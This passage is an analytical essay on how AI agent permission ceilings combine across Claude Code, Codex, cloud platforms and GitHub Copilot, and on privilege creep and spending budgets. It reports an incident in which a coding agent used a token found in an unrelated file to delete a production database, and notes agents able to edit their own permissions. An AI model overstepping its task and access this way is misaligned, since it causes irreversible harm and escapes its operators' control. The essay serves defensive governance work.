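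A few on-off settings also let a lower layer turn off a feature that the managed settings leave on. These settings combine by intersection, so the feature is available only if every layer leaves it on. For example, if any layer disables the connectors that Claude Code loads from a user's claude.ai account, a project can't restore them by setting the disabling option to false.

A deny rule always overrides permissions granted in settings files or command-line arguments. However, an extension that Anthropic calls a *mod* can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. If either is present, the deny rule holds by default, although the organisation can change that.

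#### Several managed files

A machine can receive managed settings from a web console, device-management software or a file in a system directory, and these sources can conflict. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes the two ways Claude Code handled such conflicts in August 2026.

By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose a retailer's IT team deploys a file that denies access to exported customer data. Months later, an administrator uses the web console to change how many days Claude Code keeps session records. Because the console ranks higher and now contains a policy setting, Claude Code stops applying the file, including its deny rules. It gives no warning, although a developer can see which source it skipped by running `/status`. The administrator has accidentally loosened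 a limit from the top, without any lower layer widening its own access.

The alternative is a setting called `merge`, which applies all the administrators' sources together. It combines their lists, except for the list of permitted models, which comes whole from the highest source that has one. For locks, it uses the strictest value that any source sets. A lower source's allow rules therefore become part of the policy, so Anthropic advises using `merge` only when administrators control every source below the top one.

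A retailer could use this to put a customer-service policy under an enterprise policy. The customer-service policy's deny rules and locks would nest properly, but its allow rules would still extend the enterprise's. The retailer could instead split one file-based policy into several files. Claude Code reads these in alphabetical order, and if two files set the same single-value setting, the later file's value replaces the earlier one. The enterprise's file would therefore need to come last alphabetically for its values to apply.

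A domain layer also requires a way to give different groups different policies. In August 2026, according to one version of an Anthropic page, the web console could not yet apply settings to individual groups, though administrators could deploy different files to different machines. According to another version of the page, Enterprise plans allow separate console settings for each group. If the retailer uses separate files, it has to repeat the enterprise's limits in each one, because one group's file inherits nothing from another's.

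### OpenAI Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, separates ceilings from defaults more clearly. In the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, *requirements* are constraints that users can't override, and *managed defaults* are starting values that users can change during a session. Codex restores the defaults the next time it starts.

The main requirements cover two settings. The *approval policy* determines when Codex stops for a person's agreement, and the *sandbox mode* determines what its commands can touch. For each one, an administrator lists the permitted values:

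```
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

A user may choose any listed value. These two lines exclude the policy of never asking for approval and the mode that gives commands full access to the machine. If a user's file contains an excluded value, Codex falls back to a compatible value and notifies the user.

In this form of intersection, the administrator lists the acceptable values for a setting and the user picks one, so a user who wants the read-only sandbox can have it. The web search requirement explicitly lets users turn search off even when the administrator permits only cached results, and an empty list permits only "disabled". Any setting the administrator omits is unconstrained.

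Requirements for commands are stricter still. An administrator can mark a command as "prompt" or "forbidden" but not "allow", so the managed rules can't widen authority by mistake. Codex merges these rules with the user's own, and the most restrictive decision applies. If the retailer requires a prompt for `git push`, a developer can forbid the command altogether but can't remove the prompt.

Managed defaults don't provide this protection. An administrator could use one to start every session with the sandbox's network access off, but a user could then turn it on. The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of file contain similar-looking settings. For compatibility with older versions, however, Codex treats the approval policy and sandbox mode in the managed defaults file as requirements that permit only the stated value. An administrator who meant only to suggest a cautious starting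 point may therefore have prevented users from changing it.

#### Several sources of requirements

Codex can receive requirements from OpenAI's cloud service, from Apple's device-management system and from a file on the machine, in that order of precedence. For each field, it uses the value from the highest-precedence source that sets one, even if that value is an empty list.

Suppose the retailer's cloud requirements permit the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, but a requirements file on the machines that handle payment data permits only read-only. Codex uses the cloud list because its source ranks higher, so developers on those machines may use workspace-write. Intersecting the two lists would have left only read-only. Users still can't override the requirements, but one administrator's stricter limit is ignored when another administrator's looser limit comes from a higher-ranked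 source.

The cloud service can also set different requirements for different groups of users. If a user belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first matching group rule. In OpenAI's example, the first rule permits only the read-only sandbox and a later one permits only the on-request approval policy. A user who matches both gets the sandbox restriction but no approval restriction from the group rules, because Codex doesn't add missing settings from later rules. Reordering the rules could therefore change what that user's agent may do, even if the limits in each rule stay the same.

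The retailer can get around this by repeating its company-wide limits in every group rule, or by placing them in the system file, which supplies any field that the cloud rule leaves blank. The second option requires less copying, but a group rule that sets the field still replaces the company's value.

In Codex, an administrator can permit only the read-only sandbox by default and also permit workspace-write on machines whose names match a pattern, such as the company's development servers. The exception permits more than the default, but it doesn't break the no-widening rule because both settings come from the same source. OpenAI warns that a matching name doesn't authenticate the machine. If Codex has no valid cached copy of the cloud requirements and can't fetch a new one, it continues without them.

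### Cloud platforms

Agents that work on company systems usually run under an account or role on a cloud platform. The platform's own layers limit what that account or role can do, even if the agent's settings allow more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all arrange resources in a tree with the company at the top, but lower levels inherit different things on each platform.

#### AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) comes closest to a plain intersection. As of 2025, a company could group its AWS accounts into organisational units and attach *service control policies* to the whole organisation, a unit or a single account. These policies set the most that users and roles in the accounts beneath them can do, but don't grant any permissions themselves. An action must be allowed at every level from the top of the organisation down to the account, and then granted inside the account. An explicit denial at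 any level or inside the account blocks it.

Suppose the retailer's service control policies permit reading and updating order records, and the returns-chat team gives its agent's role permission to read and delete them. The agent can only read the records, because the organisation doesn't permit deleting and the team didn't grant permission to update.

*Permissions boundaries* do the same for a single user or role. The boundary sets a maximum, and the role's ordinary policies grant permissions within it. AWS takes the union of the grants at that layer and intersects it with the ceilings. This seems sensible because a team can build an agent's permissions from small reusable pieces without exceeding what the company allows.

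Both ceilings have gaps. Service control policies don't restrict the organisation's management account, so they don't limit an agent that runs there. A policy attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, can sometimes give a user access that the permissions boundary doesn't include, unless the boundary explicitly denies it. A boundary also stops working if someone removes it, so a company that lets project teams create roles for their agents should require the boundary on every new role and deny those teams permission to detach it.

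#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud has two policy systems with similar names. One of them, the *allow policy*, records who holds which role on a resource. As of 2025, the policy in effect for a project was the union of its own allow policy and those of the folders and organisation above it. If the enterprise gives an agent's account permission to view data everywhere, the returns-chat project can't remove that permission through its own allow policy, but it can add permission to edit. A lower layer can therefore use allow policies to widen access but not to narrow it, which is the reverse of the no-widening rule.

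This is because allow policies are meant to grant access, not to cap it. Google provides separate *deny policies* for caps. They also pass down the tree and override any grant, so a denial at the top applies in every project.

An *organisation policy* restricts how people may configure resources, such as which regions a project can use, regardless of who makes the request. Everything below the organisation inherits the policy by default, but a project's own policy can replace it, so it isn't necessarily an enterprise ceiling. If the organisation permits only European regions and the project's policy permits American ones, the project may use American regions. An administrator can merge the two lists instead, but the project's policy can still add permitted values, and only the denied values reliably carry through.

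Google's inheritance rules would let a project widen an organisation policy, so the policy works as a ceiling only while the people running projects can't edit it. Google controls who can edit it through a separate administrator role, which the company can reserve for central staff.

#### Azure

Microsoft's Azure Policy checks how people configure cloud resources. As of 2025, a company could assign a policy to a *management group*, which contains subscriptions and other management groups, and the policy applied to everything beneath it. Assignments at lower levels added conditions without replacing those set above. If the enterprise denies resources outside Europe and a subscription denies resources outside Germany, a new database in that subscription must be in Germany. If the subscription permitted America instead, the enterprise's policy would still block resources there.

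Azure allows exceptions to a policy through exclusions, which are part of the policy assignment, and through *exemptions*, which are separate records for a resource or a lower level of the resource hierarchy. Creating an exemption requires permission over both the original assignment and the exempted resource, so a project team with full control of its own resources can't exempt itself from an enterprise policy unless someone has also given it permission over that policy's assignment.

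Azure role assignments pass down the tree and add up, much like Google's allow policies, so administrators shouldn't expect them to enforce a restriction across every subscription as Azure Policy can. Limits on any of these platforms can stop the agent's role from deleting an order table, but the refund service, or a check in front of it, has to enforce the retailer's $200 refund threshold.

### GitHub Copilot

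A company's GitHub enterprise can contain many organisations, and a developer may receive GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, through more than one of them. As of 2025, the enterprise could turn a Copilot feature on or off for everyone, or let each organisation decide. If the enterprise set the feature itself, no organisation could change that setting.

When an enterprise left a decision to its organisations, GitHub resolved conflicts between their settings feature by feature. For most features, the least restrictive setting applied, so a developer got the feature if any of their organisations had turned it on. For some sensitive settings, such as whether Copilot may suggest code that matches public code, the most restrictive setting applied.

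Under the least restrictive rule, a developer licensed through several organisations at the same level gets any feature that at least one of them allows. If the retailer's payments organisation turns off a Copilot feature and its website organisation turns it on, a developer with a Copilot licence from both has the feature, though the payments managers may believe they have withheld it. Neither organisation sits above the other, so this doesn't literally break the no-widening rule, but it does defeat the purpose of the stricter limit. The enterprise can prevent this by making the decision itself, but that also removes the website team's freedom to choose.

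### The products compared

No product in this group combines settings the same way for every policy type, so each type needs its own row. Each date refers to when the product behaved as described.

| Product and policy | Date | How layers combine | Can a lower layer widen? | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, single values | Autumn 2026 | Override, managed settings first | Yes, where managed settings leave the value blank or set only a default | A managed value or, for models, `availableModels` |
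| Claude Code, allow rules | Autumn 2026 | Union | Yes | `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, or a managed ask or deny rule |
| Claude Code, deny rules | Autumn 2026 | Every denial applies | No, apart from some installed mods | Built in for settings files; managed settings also hold against mods by default |
| Codex, requirements | June 2026 | The user chooses within the permitted values; between sources, the first to set a field wins | No, for the fields that a requirement covers | `allowed_approval_policies`, `allowed_sandbox_modes` and similar lists |
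| Codex, managed defaults | June 2026 | Override at launch | Yes, during a session | A requirement for the same setting |
| AWS, service control policies and permissions boundaries | 2025 | Intersection | No, with the gaps described above | Built in, if teams can't detach the policies |
| Google Cloud, allow policies | 2025 | Union | Yes | A deny policy at a higher level |
| Google Cloud, organisation policies | 2025 | Override or merge | Yes, if its administrators can edit the policy | Keeping the policy administrator role at the centre |
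| Azure Policy | 2025 | Every assignment applies | Only through an exemption | Control over who may grant exemptions |
| GitHub Copilot | 2025 | Enterprise override; otherwise the least restrictive organisation for most features | Yes, where the enterprise leaves the choice open | An enterprise-wide setting |

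## Privilege creep and how much of it the rule prevents

Several of these products let a project widen the limits the company set. But authority can also grow when the software correctly applies the minimum at every layer. pravitech claims that nesting "is what prevents dynamic authority from becoming privilege creep". This is true of dynamic authority, a tier that software raises and lowers while the agent runs, because good conditions can't raise an agent's authority above its ceiling. Most privilege creep happens more slowly, as people grant access and connect new systems, then forget about both. The rule affects only part of this.

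### Five ways authority grows

The most familiar route to privilege creep is access that someone grants for one job and nobody removes. In April 2026 an AI coding agent used an API token, which works like a password for software, to delete the production database of PocketOS, a start-up. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working in a test environment when its credentials failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains.

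In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, the company that hosted the database. He confirms that the token was long-lived and covered the whole account. He says Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make it obvious which one to choose. According to the AI Incident Database, however, every token for Railway's command-line tool carried blanket permissions. Either way, a credential for managing domains could delete a database. Railway recovered the data after about 30 hours of disruption.

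Agents shared by several teams are especially prone to collecting grants. The security vendor Wing Security, in an article for The Hacker News, says these agents keep their access as teams add integrations and people change roles. Such an agent can end up with more access than any one of its users, who can then do through the agent what they couldn't do directly. Wing offers no data on how often this happens.

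A permission can also come to give more access without anyone editing it. For years Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps weren't secrets and could sit in a web page's public code. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that when a developer enabled Gemini, Google's AI service, on the same cloud project, the old keys could start to work for Gemini too, without any warning. Anyone who copied a key from the web page could then read files the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges.

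Leon's firm, Truffle Security, searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. One belonged to Google and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google first replied that it intended this behaviour, but it later began to restrict the exposed keys and in January 2026 classified the fault as a privilege escalation. New keys were "unrestricted" by default, so they worked for every service enabled on the project, including services added after the key was created.

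A single employee may be able to loosen a limit locally through one dialog box. Context.ai, a start-up, offered consumers AI agents that could act in their other applications. According to its *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of the web-hosting company Vercel signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted. An intruder at Context.ai then stole access tokens and apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Paganini (2026), in *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed*, quotes Vercel as confirming that the attacker came in through Context.ai and took over the employee's account. The attacker reached some internal systems and a limited amount of customer-related data.

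Other agents outlive their purpose. Subbarayalu gives the example of a campaign agent, at a company she doesn't name, that kept reading live customer data for three months after the campaign ended because nobody had shut it down. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that the vendor Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant ones through a web address that didn't verify who sent the request.

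Finally, the ceiling itself can rise. Suppose the retailer's council raises the enterprise maximum from $500 to $1,000 so that a new furniture business can refund returned sofas. No agent gains authority that day, but the customer-service managers may now set a limit of $800 for their own projects. Many companies appear to be loosening limits. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, covered in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. In the retailer's terms, those actions moved from Propose to Execute. The figure doesn't measure how many of these changes were deliberate.

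### From $50 to $200 without breaking a rule

The returns-chat team did not begin with a refund limit of $200. Suppose it launched the agent at $50 and raised the limit three times in its first year:

| Month | Reason | New limit | Increase | Domain ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Launch | $50 | | $300 |
| March | Customers return winter coats, which cost more than most orders | $80 | $30 | $300 |
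| June | A two-week sale causes a backlog | $120 | $40 | $300 |
| September | Two members of staff leave | $200 | $80 | $300 |

Each new limit is below $300, so the software accepts it. The largest refund that the agent can pay by mistake has quadrupled, although nobody decided to quadruple it. At each step the team compared the new figure with the last one and the software compared it with the ceiling, but neither compared it with the original $50. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a proposal for permissions that expand and contract with an agent's work, warns that "individually reasonable additions can accumulate into over-entitlement".

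The $200 limit may be right if the agent has handled coats well and the shop still lacks staff. The June increase is harder to defend, because the sale ended after two weeks and the extra $40 stayed. September's request started from that higher limit, so it looked like an increase of $80 when it was $120 more than the team's normal work had needed.

### The argument for the rule

The case for relying on the no-widening rule has three premises:

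1. Harmful growth comes from lower layers that enlarge their own authority.
2. Software checks every lower grant against the layer above.
3. The top ceiling doesn't move unless someone decides to move it.

Therefore, growth in authority is bounded.

The conclusion depends only on the checks working and the ceiling staying fixed. Let *A*(*t*) be an agent's refund limit at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) the enterprise ceiling. If the checks work, *A*(*t*) ≤ *C*(*t*) at all times. If nobody has moved the ceiling, *C*(*t*) = *C*(0), so *A*(*t*) ≤ *C*(0). The retailer's council can then be sure that no agent will pay more than $500 in one refund, without knowing how many projects exist or what their limits are, which is useful in a company with hundreds of agents.

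The rule limits how far privileges can grow. Whether this prevents most of the harm depends on whether the harm comes from lower layers and on how high the limit is.

A ceiling has to be high enough for the most demanding project beneath it. If three customer-service projects need limits of $50, $200 and $300, the domain's ceiling must be at least $300, so the first project's limit could still creep up by $250. Without a domain layer, the only ceiling would be the enterprise's $500, and that limit could creep up by $450. A domain ceiling therefore reduces creep most when the projects under it have similar needs. If a company puts very different projects into one domain, the ceiling still holds but is too high to prevent much creep in most of them.

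#### Whether harmful growth comes from lower layers

Only one of the five routes clearly fits this premise.

| Route | What changes | What the no-widening rule does |
|---|---|---|
| A grant nobody removes | The work shrinks or ends, and the grant stays | Nothing, if the grant is under the ceiling |
| A new integration | The same permission reaches more systems | Blocks the new reach only if the ceiling lists the permitted systems |
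| Local loosening | The project's own setting | Stops it at the ceiling |
| An agent left running | The purpose ends | Nothing |
| A rising ceiling | The top limit | Nothing; lower layers get more room |

The no-widening rule can prevent local loosening only if somebody has set a ceiling. As far as Context.ai could tell, Vercel's settings allowed the employee's grant, so the employee didn't exceed a company limit. A limit on which outside applications staff could connect, or on what those applications could request, would probably have blocked the grant. The rule would then have worked as intended, but someone at the enterprise layer would first have had to see the need for that limit.

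Many agents also have too much access from their first day. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) covers data that the vendor Nudge Security gathered from its customers' systems. Employees build agents inside sales and project-tracking software, and those agents often run on the employee's own credentials. A sales manager's agent can reach whatever the manager can, and may keep that access when the manager changes jobs within the company. If the company's ceiling for the agent is "whatever its creator may do", the agent satisfies the rule even though it has far more access than its task requires.

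Permissions can also be harmless separately but risky together. Suppose a warehouse agent is allowed to mark parcels as returned, and the returns-chat agent checks that mark before it pays a refund. The warehouse agent has no authority over money, but an error in its records can cause a mistaken refund even when both agents stay within their ceilings. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such combinations, and proposes a way to find them before the agents go live.

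His method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It then measures how far apart in the company their permissions lie. For any two resources, let *D* be the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, counting the whole enterprise as 0 and a domain as 1. The distance is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

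where *F* runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Two ordinary resources in the same domain score 1/8, and two in different domains score 1/2. Sensitivity can at most double a score, so a pair that spans two domains always outranks a pair within one. For an arrow based on shared data, Parisel takes the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read, and keeps the arrow if that figure reaches a threshold the company has chosen. With a threshold of 1/2, the warehouse and returns-chat agents would come up for review. The method finds possible influence, as Parisel acknowledges, and not evidence that data actually flowed or that anything went wrong. He illustrates it with a representative company and doesn't report a trial in a real one.

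#### Whether every grant gets a check

The PocketOS case shows how a grant can escape the comparison altogether. The token was in a file, and Railway would accept the same requests from anyone who presented it, so restricting the agent to its test environment in a settings file would not have changed what the token could do. With a project-level token, Railway itself would have refused to delete anything elsewhere.

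The outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) are less clear. In early 2026 the *Financial Times* linked at least two of them to AI tools. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's unnamed sources alleged that the tools had the same permissions as human workers and that their output didn't go through the approval that human work usually does. Amazon confirms a single event, in December 2025, which interrupted a cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. It blames a misconfigured role, denies that AI was the cause and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

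Amazon's own account supports one outage in which access was wider than the company intended, but not the stronger claim that an AI tool caused it. Amazon argues that a person or any other developer tool could have done the same damage with that role. This is plausible, and it is also a good reason to limit the role. Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether a higher ceiling applied. If one did and it permitted changes to production, the role could have been misconfigured and still complied with the no-widening rule. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems.

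Many companies don't check an agent's action against its limits when the agent acts. *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey by the vendor Cequence Security and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, found that 34% of organisations evaluated an agent's authorisation at each action. Another vendor, Delinea, put the figure for checking AI access against policy in real time at about 51%, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). The survey questions differed, but in both cases many agents were relying on permissions that someone had approved once. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees also admitted to having bypassed approval at some point to use AI tools on work systems, and a central policy can't limit connections that the people who maintain it don't know about.

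#### Whether the top ceiling stays put

A decision about something else can change a top ceiling. For example, a Claude Code administrator who changes a record-keeping setting can accidentally switch off a file of prohibitions.

Agents might also change the ceiling themselves. Biometric Update's *Lack of visibility into AI agents and identities brings threats to orgs* covers a survey of 512 organisations by the vendor Permiso Security, in which almost all respondents said their AI systems could create or modify identities and permissions. These may often be modest changes, such as setting up an account for a new employee. But an agent that can edit the policy store can edit the limits in it, so the rest of the scheme depends on the enterprise limit that bars agents from changing access controls by themselves.

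A third weakness is a ceiling defined by reference to something that changes, like Google's "every service enabled on this project". Enabling another service widens the ceiling, even though its wording stays the same. A ceiling that lists the permitted services by name avoids this, but someone has to update the list whenever the company adopts a new service.

Even when only a deliberate decision can move the ceiling, the rule doesn't specify who should decide or how high the ceiling should be. If the retailer's council allowed Commit and $1 million per refund, every project could allow the same and still comply. The rule also doesn't require any change to the grant when a new model makes the agent more capable.

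### How much excess access there is

The largest measurement of excess access, Oso and Cyera's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), covers people rather than agents. It analysed how 2.4 million workers used 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. The workers never touched 96% of their permissions or 91% of the sensitive data they could access, and 31% of them could change or delete sensitive data. Both companies, which sell products to address excess access, argue that unused access does little harm while a person holds it but becomes dangerous when an agent inherits it, because agents work continuously and "will exercise every capability available to them". The study didn't measure agents' behaviour, so this claim about what they will do is a strong prediction rather than a finding. The study does give a good idea of how much access an agent receives when it borrows an employee's login.

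Most of the evidence on agents themselves comes from surveys. Cequence found that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% of organisations gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions. The password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), agents reached data outside their approval at about four in ten organisations, and 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. A third of the developers who used agents reported a breach or security incident at their company tied to non-human accounts with too many privileges. Ordinary scripts and services also use such accounts, so some of these incidents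 may not have involved AI agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that most agreed agents often receive more access than their tasks need, and most said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a human or another system. Even so, 57% were moderately or highly confident that their own agents had appropriate access.

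Most of these figures come from companies that sell a remedy, and survey respondents are estimating things they often can't see. The figures are consistent enough that excess access is likely to be common, but how common is much less certain. They are also weak evidence of creep in particular, because they measure access at one moment and would look the same whether it had grown gradually or been excessive from the start. Testing the rule would require following companies with and without nested ceilings for a year or two and comparing how their agents' permissions changed.

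### Expiry, review and removal

Since the rule doesn't prevent growth under the ceiling, a company needs other ways to reduce it. The simplest is an expiry date. If the returns-chat team's June increase had expired after the two-week sale, the limit would have gone back from $120 to $80. In September the team would have had to request an increase from $80 to $200, which a manager is more likely to question.

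*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests a measure called authority-time, which adds up the extra authority an agent holds over the course of a task. Applying this measure to the retailer's standing limit gives the June increase a total of 560 dollar-days ($40 × 14 days) if it ends with the sale. If the increase stays for twelve weeks, the total is 3,360 dollar-days, and five-sixths of that comes after the sale, when the increase serves no purpose.

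Some systems already issue short-lived grants. GitHub can give an application a token that expires after one hour and covers only named code repositories and permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that for shorter grants, either the service must be able to revoke them online or an intermediary must handle the agent's requests. But 19% of the agents in Arrakis's data had non-expiring keys in their configuration.

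Expiry can also cause outages. A network administrator in 1Password's survey described a major one that happened because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew until systems failed. Every expiring grant therefore needs an owner who gets a warning in time to renew it. Cancelling a credential does not always stop an agent at once. Some of the organisations in Delinea's survey could revoke credentials immediately but needed longer to end a session already under way.

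Access reviews catch permissions that have no expiry date. To find drift, the reviewer should see the original limit, the current limit and the recent pattern of use side by side. For returns chat, those would be $50, $200 and the refunds the agent has actually paid. Someone also needs to be responsible for the outcome of each review. Arrakis's chief executive blames dormant access on the fact that "in most companies nobody owns it". Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio adds that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". By the time they might restrict it, people rely on the agent and nobody wants to risk breaking it.

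According to IT-Online, Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in production. The forecast doesn't distinguish between a company that lowers one agent from Execute to Propose and one that shuts down its whole programme, so even if it proves correct, it won't show how serious the failures were.

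Removing unused permissions is easier to automate, because software can compare what an agent may do with what it has done, but it is hard to choose how long to wait. Some of the agents that Arrakis studied run monthly or quarterly, and a rule that removed access after 60 idle days would disable a quarterly stock-taking agent before each run. Waiting 180 days would avoid this but leave abandoned agents with working credentials for that time. Usage is also imperfect evidence of need, since an agent that regularly reads files it was never meant to see would keep its access to them.

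Software could also take over some of the granting. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts which permissions a user would give an agent. It was right 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident, and 66.9% of the time for users with no history. But the same research found that users tend to grant too much, and a model that learns from their choices could do the same. Users also became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes, which suggests that people judge access partly by recent performance, not only by what the task requires.

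A more ambitious approach is to replace agents' standing permissions with a new set for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it alongside the agent's role and the company's policy and issue only the credentials the task needs. These permissions end with the task, so they don't accumulate. The paper concludes that this is feasible, and that an agent can't misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable it becomes. But the agent may still find a credential elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did when it caused damage with a token nobody had given it.

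## Limits on single actions and limits on totals

Expiry dates and reviews can stop an agent's refund limit from rising gradually, but they don't restrict how often the agent uses it. *The Autonomy Gradient*, a post by pravitech, opens with an example. In September 2024 a fintech company let a customer-service agent pay refunds under $500. One Friday afternoon a single customer repeatedly asked for $480, and in under two hours the agent had paid out more than $1,900. A person reading the weekend reports found the fraud on Monday. The post gives no source and doesn't name the company, so the story is best read as an illustration, but the arithmetic is sound, since four refunds of $480 come to $1,920 and each is within the limit.

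pravitech's diagnosis is that the company granted authority statically while the risk was dynamic. That seems slightly off. A fixed limit of $1,000 per customer per day is just as static, and it would have blocked the third payment. What the company lacked was a limit on the total. The cap of three refunds per session in pravitech's sample program comes close to one, but at $480 each it still lets $1,440 out per session, and a customer who opens a new session may be able to start again.

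### Ceilings and budgets

Software checks each action against the ceiling separately, and earlier actions don't lower the ceiling. An agent that has just paid a $200 refund under a $200 ceiling may pay another. A *budget* limits a total, and each action uses some of it up. If every payment is at most *C*, *n* payments total at most *n* × *C*, but the chain of minimums doesn't limit *n*.

Adding a daily cap at each layer doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose the retailer's customer-service domain may pay out $5,000 a day through its agents, and each of its twelve projects also has a daily cap of $5,000. The no-widening rule compares each project's cap with the domain's, and every project passes because the caps are equal. Together, the projects may pay out 12 × $5,000 = $60,000 a day.

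Let *B* be the domain's cap, *bⱼ* the cap of project *j* and *sⱼ* what that project has spent today. The no-widening rule checks that

*bⱼ* ≤ *B* for every project *j*

but the domain's budget holds only if

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₂ ≤ *B*

Even with only two agents, each can stay within a limit while their total exceeds it. Heng's *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of a budget of 10 with nothing spent. Two agents each check their own spending and each spend 6, for a total of 12. Both checks were correct given what each agent could see, since neither could see the other's spending. Heng proves that independent checks of this kind can never protect a shared budget, so either the agents must coordinate or someone must restructure the budget.

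The gap widens as a company adds agents. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day. A price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the total money at risk exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With ten agents the total stayed within the limit, and with a thousand it reached 48 times the limit. The last figure depends heavily on the simulation's choice to keep the limit at $250,000 as the number of agents grew. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably tolerate more risk, but it would still need a way to track the combined value of their orders.

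A budget also has to cover the right group. The retailer's $5,000 domain cap would not have stopped the fintech fraud, because $1,920 is well below the cap. Stopping it would have required a separate budget for each customer.

### Dividing the money, counting it, or promising too much of it

The retailer could divide the $5,000 among its twelve projects. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting agents' resource use, describes dividing a budget equally, in proportion to expected work, or through a coordinator that sets shares after agents make requests. The framework also reserves part of the budget, typically 10–15%, for unexpected costs. With a 10% reserve, an equal share is ($5,000 − $500) / 12 = $375, so the returns-chat agent could pay one full $200 refund but not two. If returns chat usually accounts for a third of the domain's refunds, its proportional share of the remaining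 $4,500 would be $1,500.

Once the shares are set, each project has to track only its own spending. But money sits unused in quiet projects while a busy one turns customers away. *Agent Contracts* returns the unspent part of a finished agent's share to a common pool, but this helps less with projects that run all day. The software must also reject negative shares, since shares of $6,000 and −$1,000 would still add up to $5,000. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), software for coordinating agents, accepted negative amounts, so an agent could enlarge its own allowance by splitting it.

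Another remedy is a shared counter that the software checks before every payment. Any project can use whatever remains, so no money goes unused while another project needs it. But one faulty project could spend the full $5,000 in the morning and leave the other eleven with nothing until the next day. In one of Mohammadi's tests, a rogue workflow reduced a well-behaved one to 48% of its normal throughput. Adding a sub-budget of 60% of the total raised the figure to 89%.

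The retailer could also deliberately over-allocate by giving each project a daily cap of $1,000, or $12,000 in total, and stopping all payments when a shared counter reaches $5,000. A faulty project could then take at most a fifth of the day's money, while a busy one could use far more than an equal share. Operating systems often ration memory among programs this way. Over-allocation works as long as the projects are busy at different times. If a product recall made them all busy at once, the first five to reach their caps would leave nothing for the other seven.

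The twelve caps of $5,000 are an extreme over-allocation, but they would be safe for the domain if something stopped payments at the total. The $1,000 caps with a shared counter seem the best choice for the retailer, because its projects differ in size and their busy days are hard to predict. Refunds could continue that day after the counter reaches $5,000 if the software lowered the agents from Execute to Propose and staff approved the remaining refunds under their own rules.

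### What a shared counter requires

The software has to check the counter and update it in a single step. Suppose the projects have paid $4,800 of a $5,000 daily limit and two agents are each about to pay $200. If both read the counter before either updates it, both see $200 left and both pay, bringing the total to $5,200. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, compared counters in code that ran several agents at once. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unlocked counter and in none with a properly locked one. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets for model use, from 21 software frameworks. These were public bug reports chosen because something went wrong, so they show that the problem recurs in independent projects but not how common it is.

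Telling the agents how much is left doesn't replace enforcement. Heng gave a team of three agents a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team, and ran each arrangement five times:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| No shared control | 5 of 5 |
| Agents see a live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 for two of the agents | 0 of 5 |

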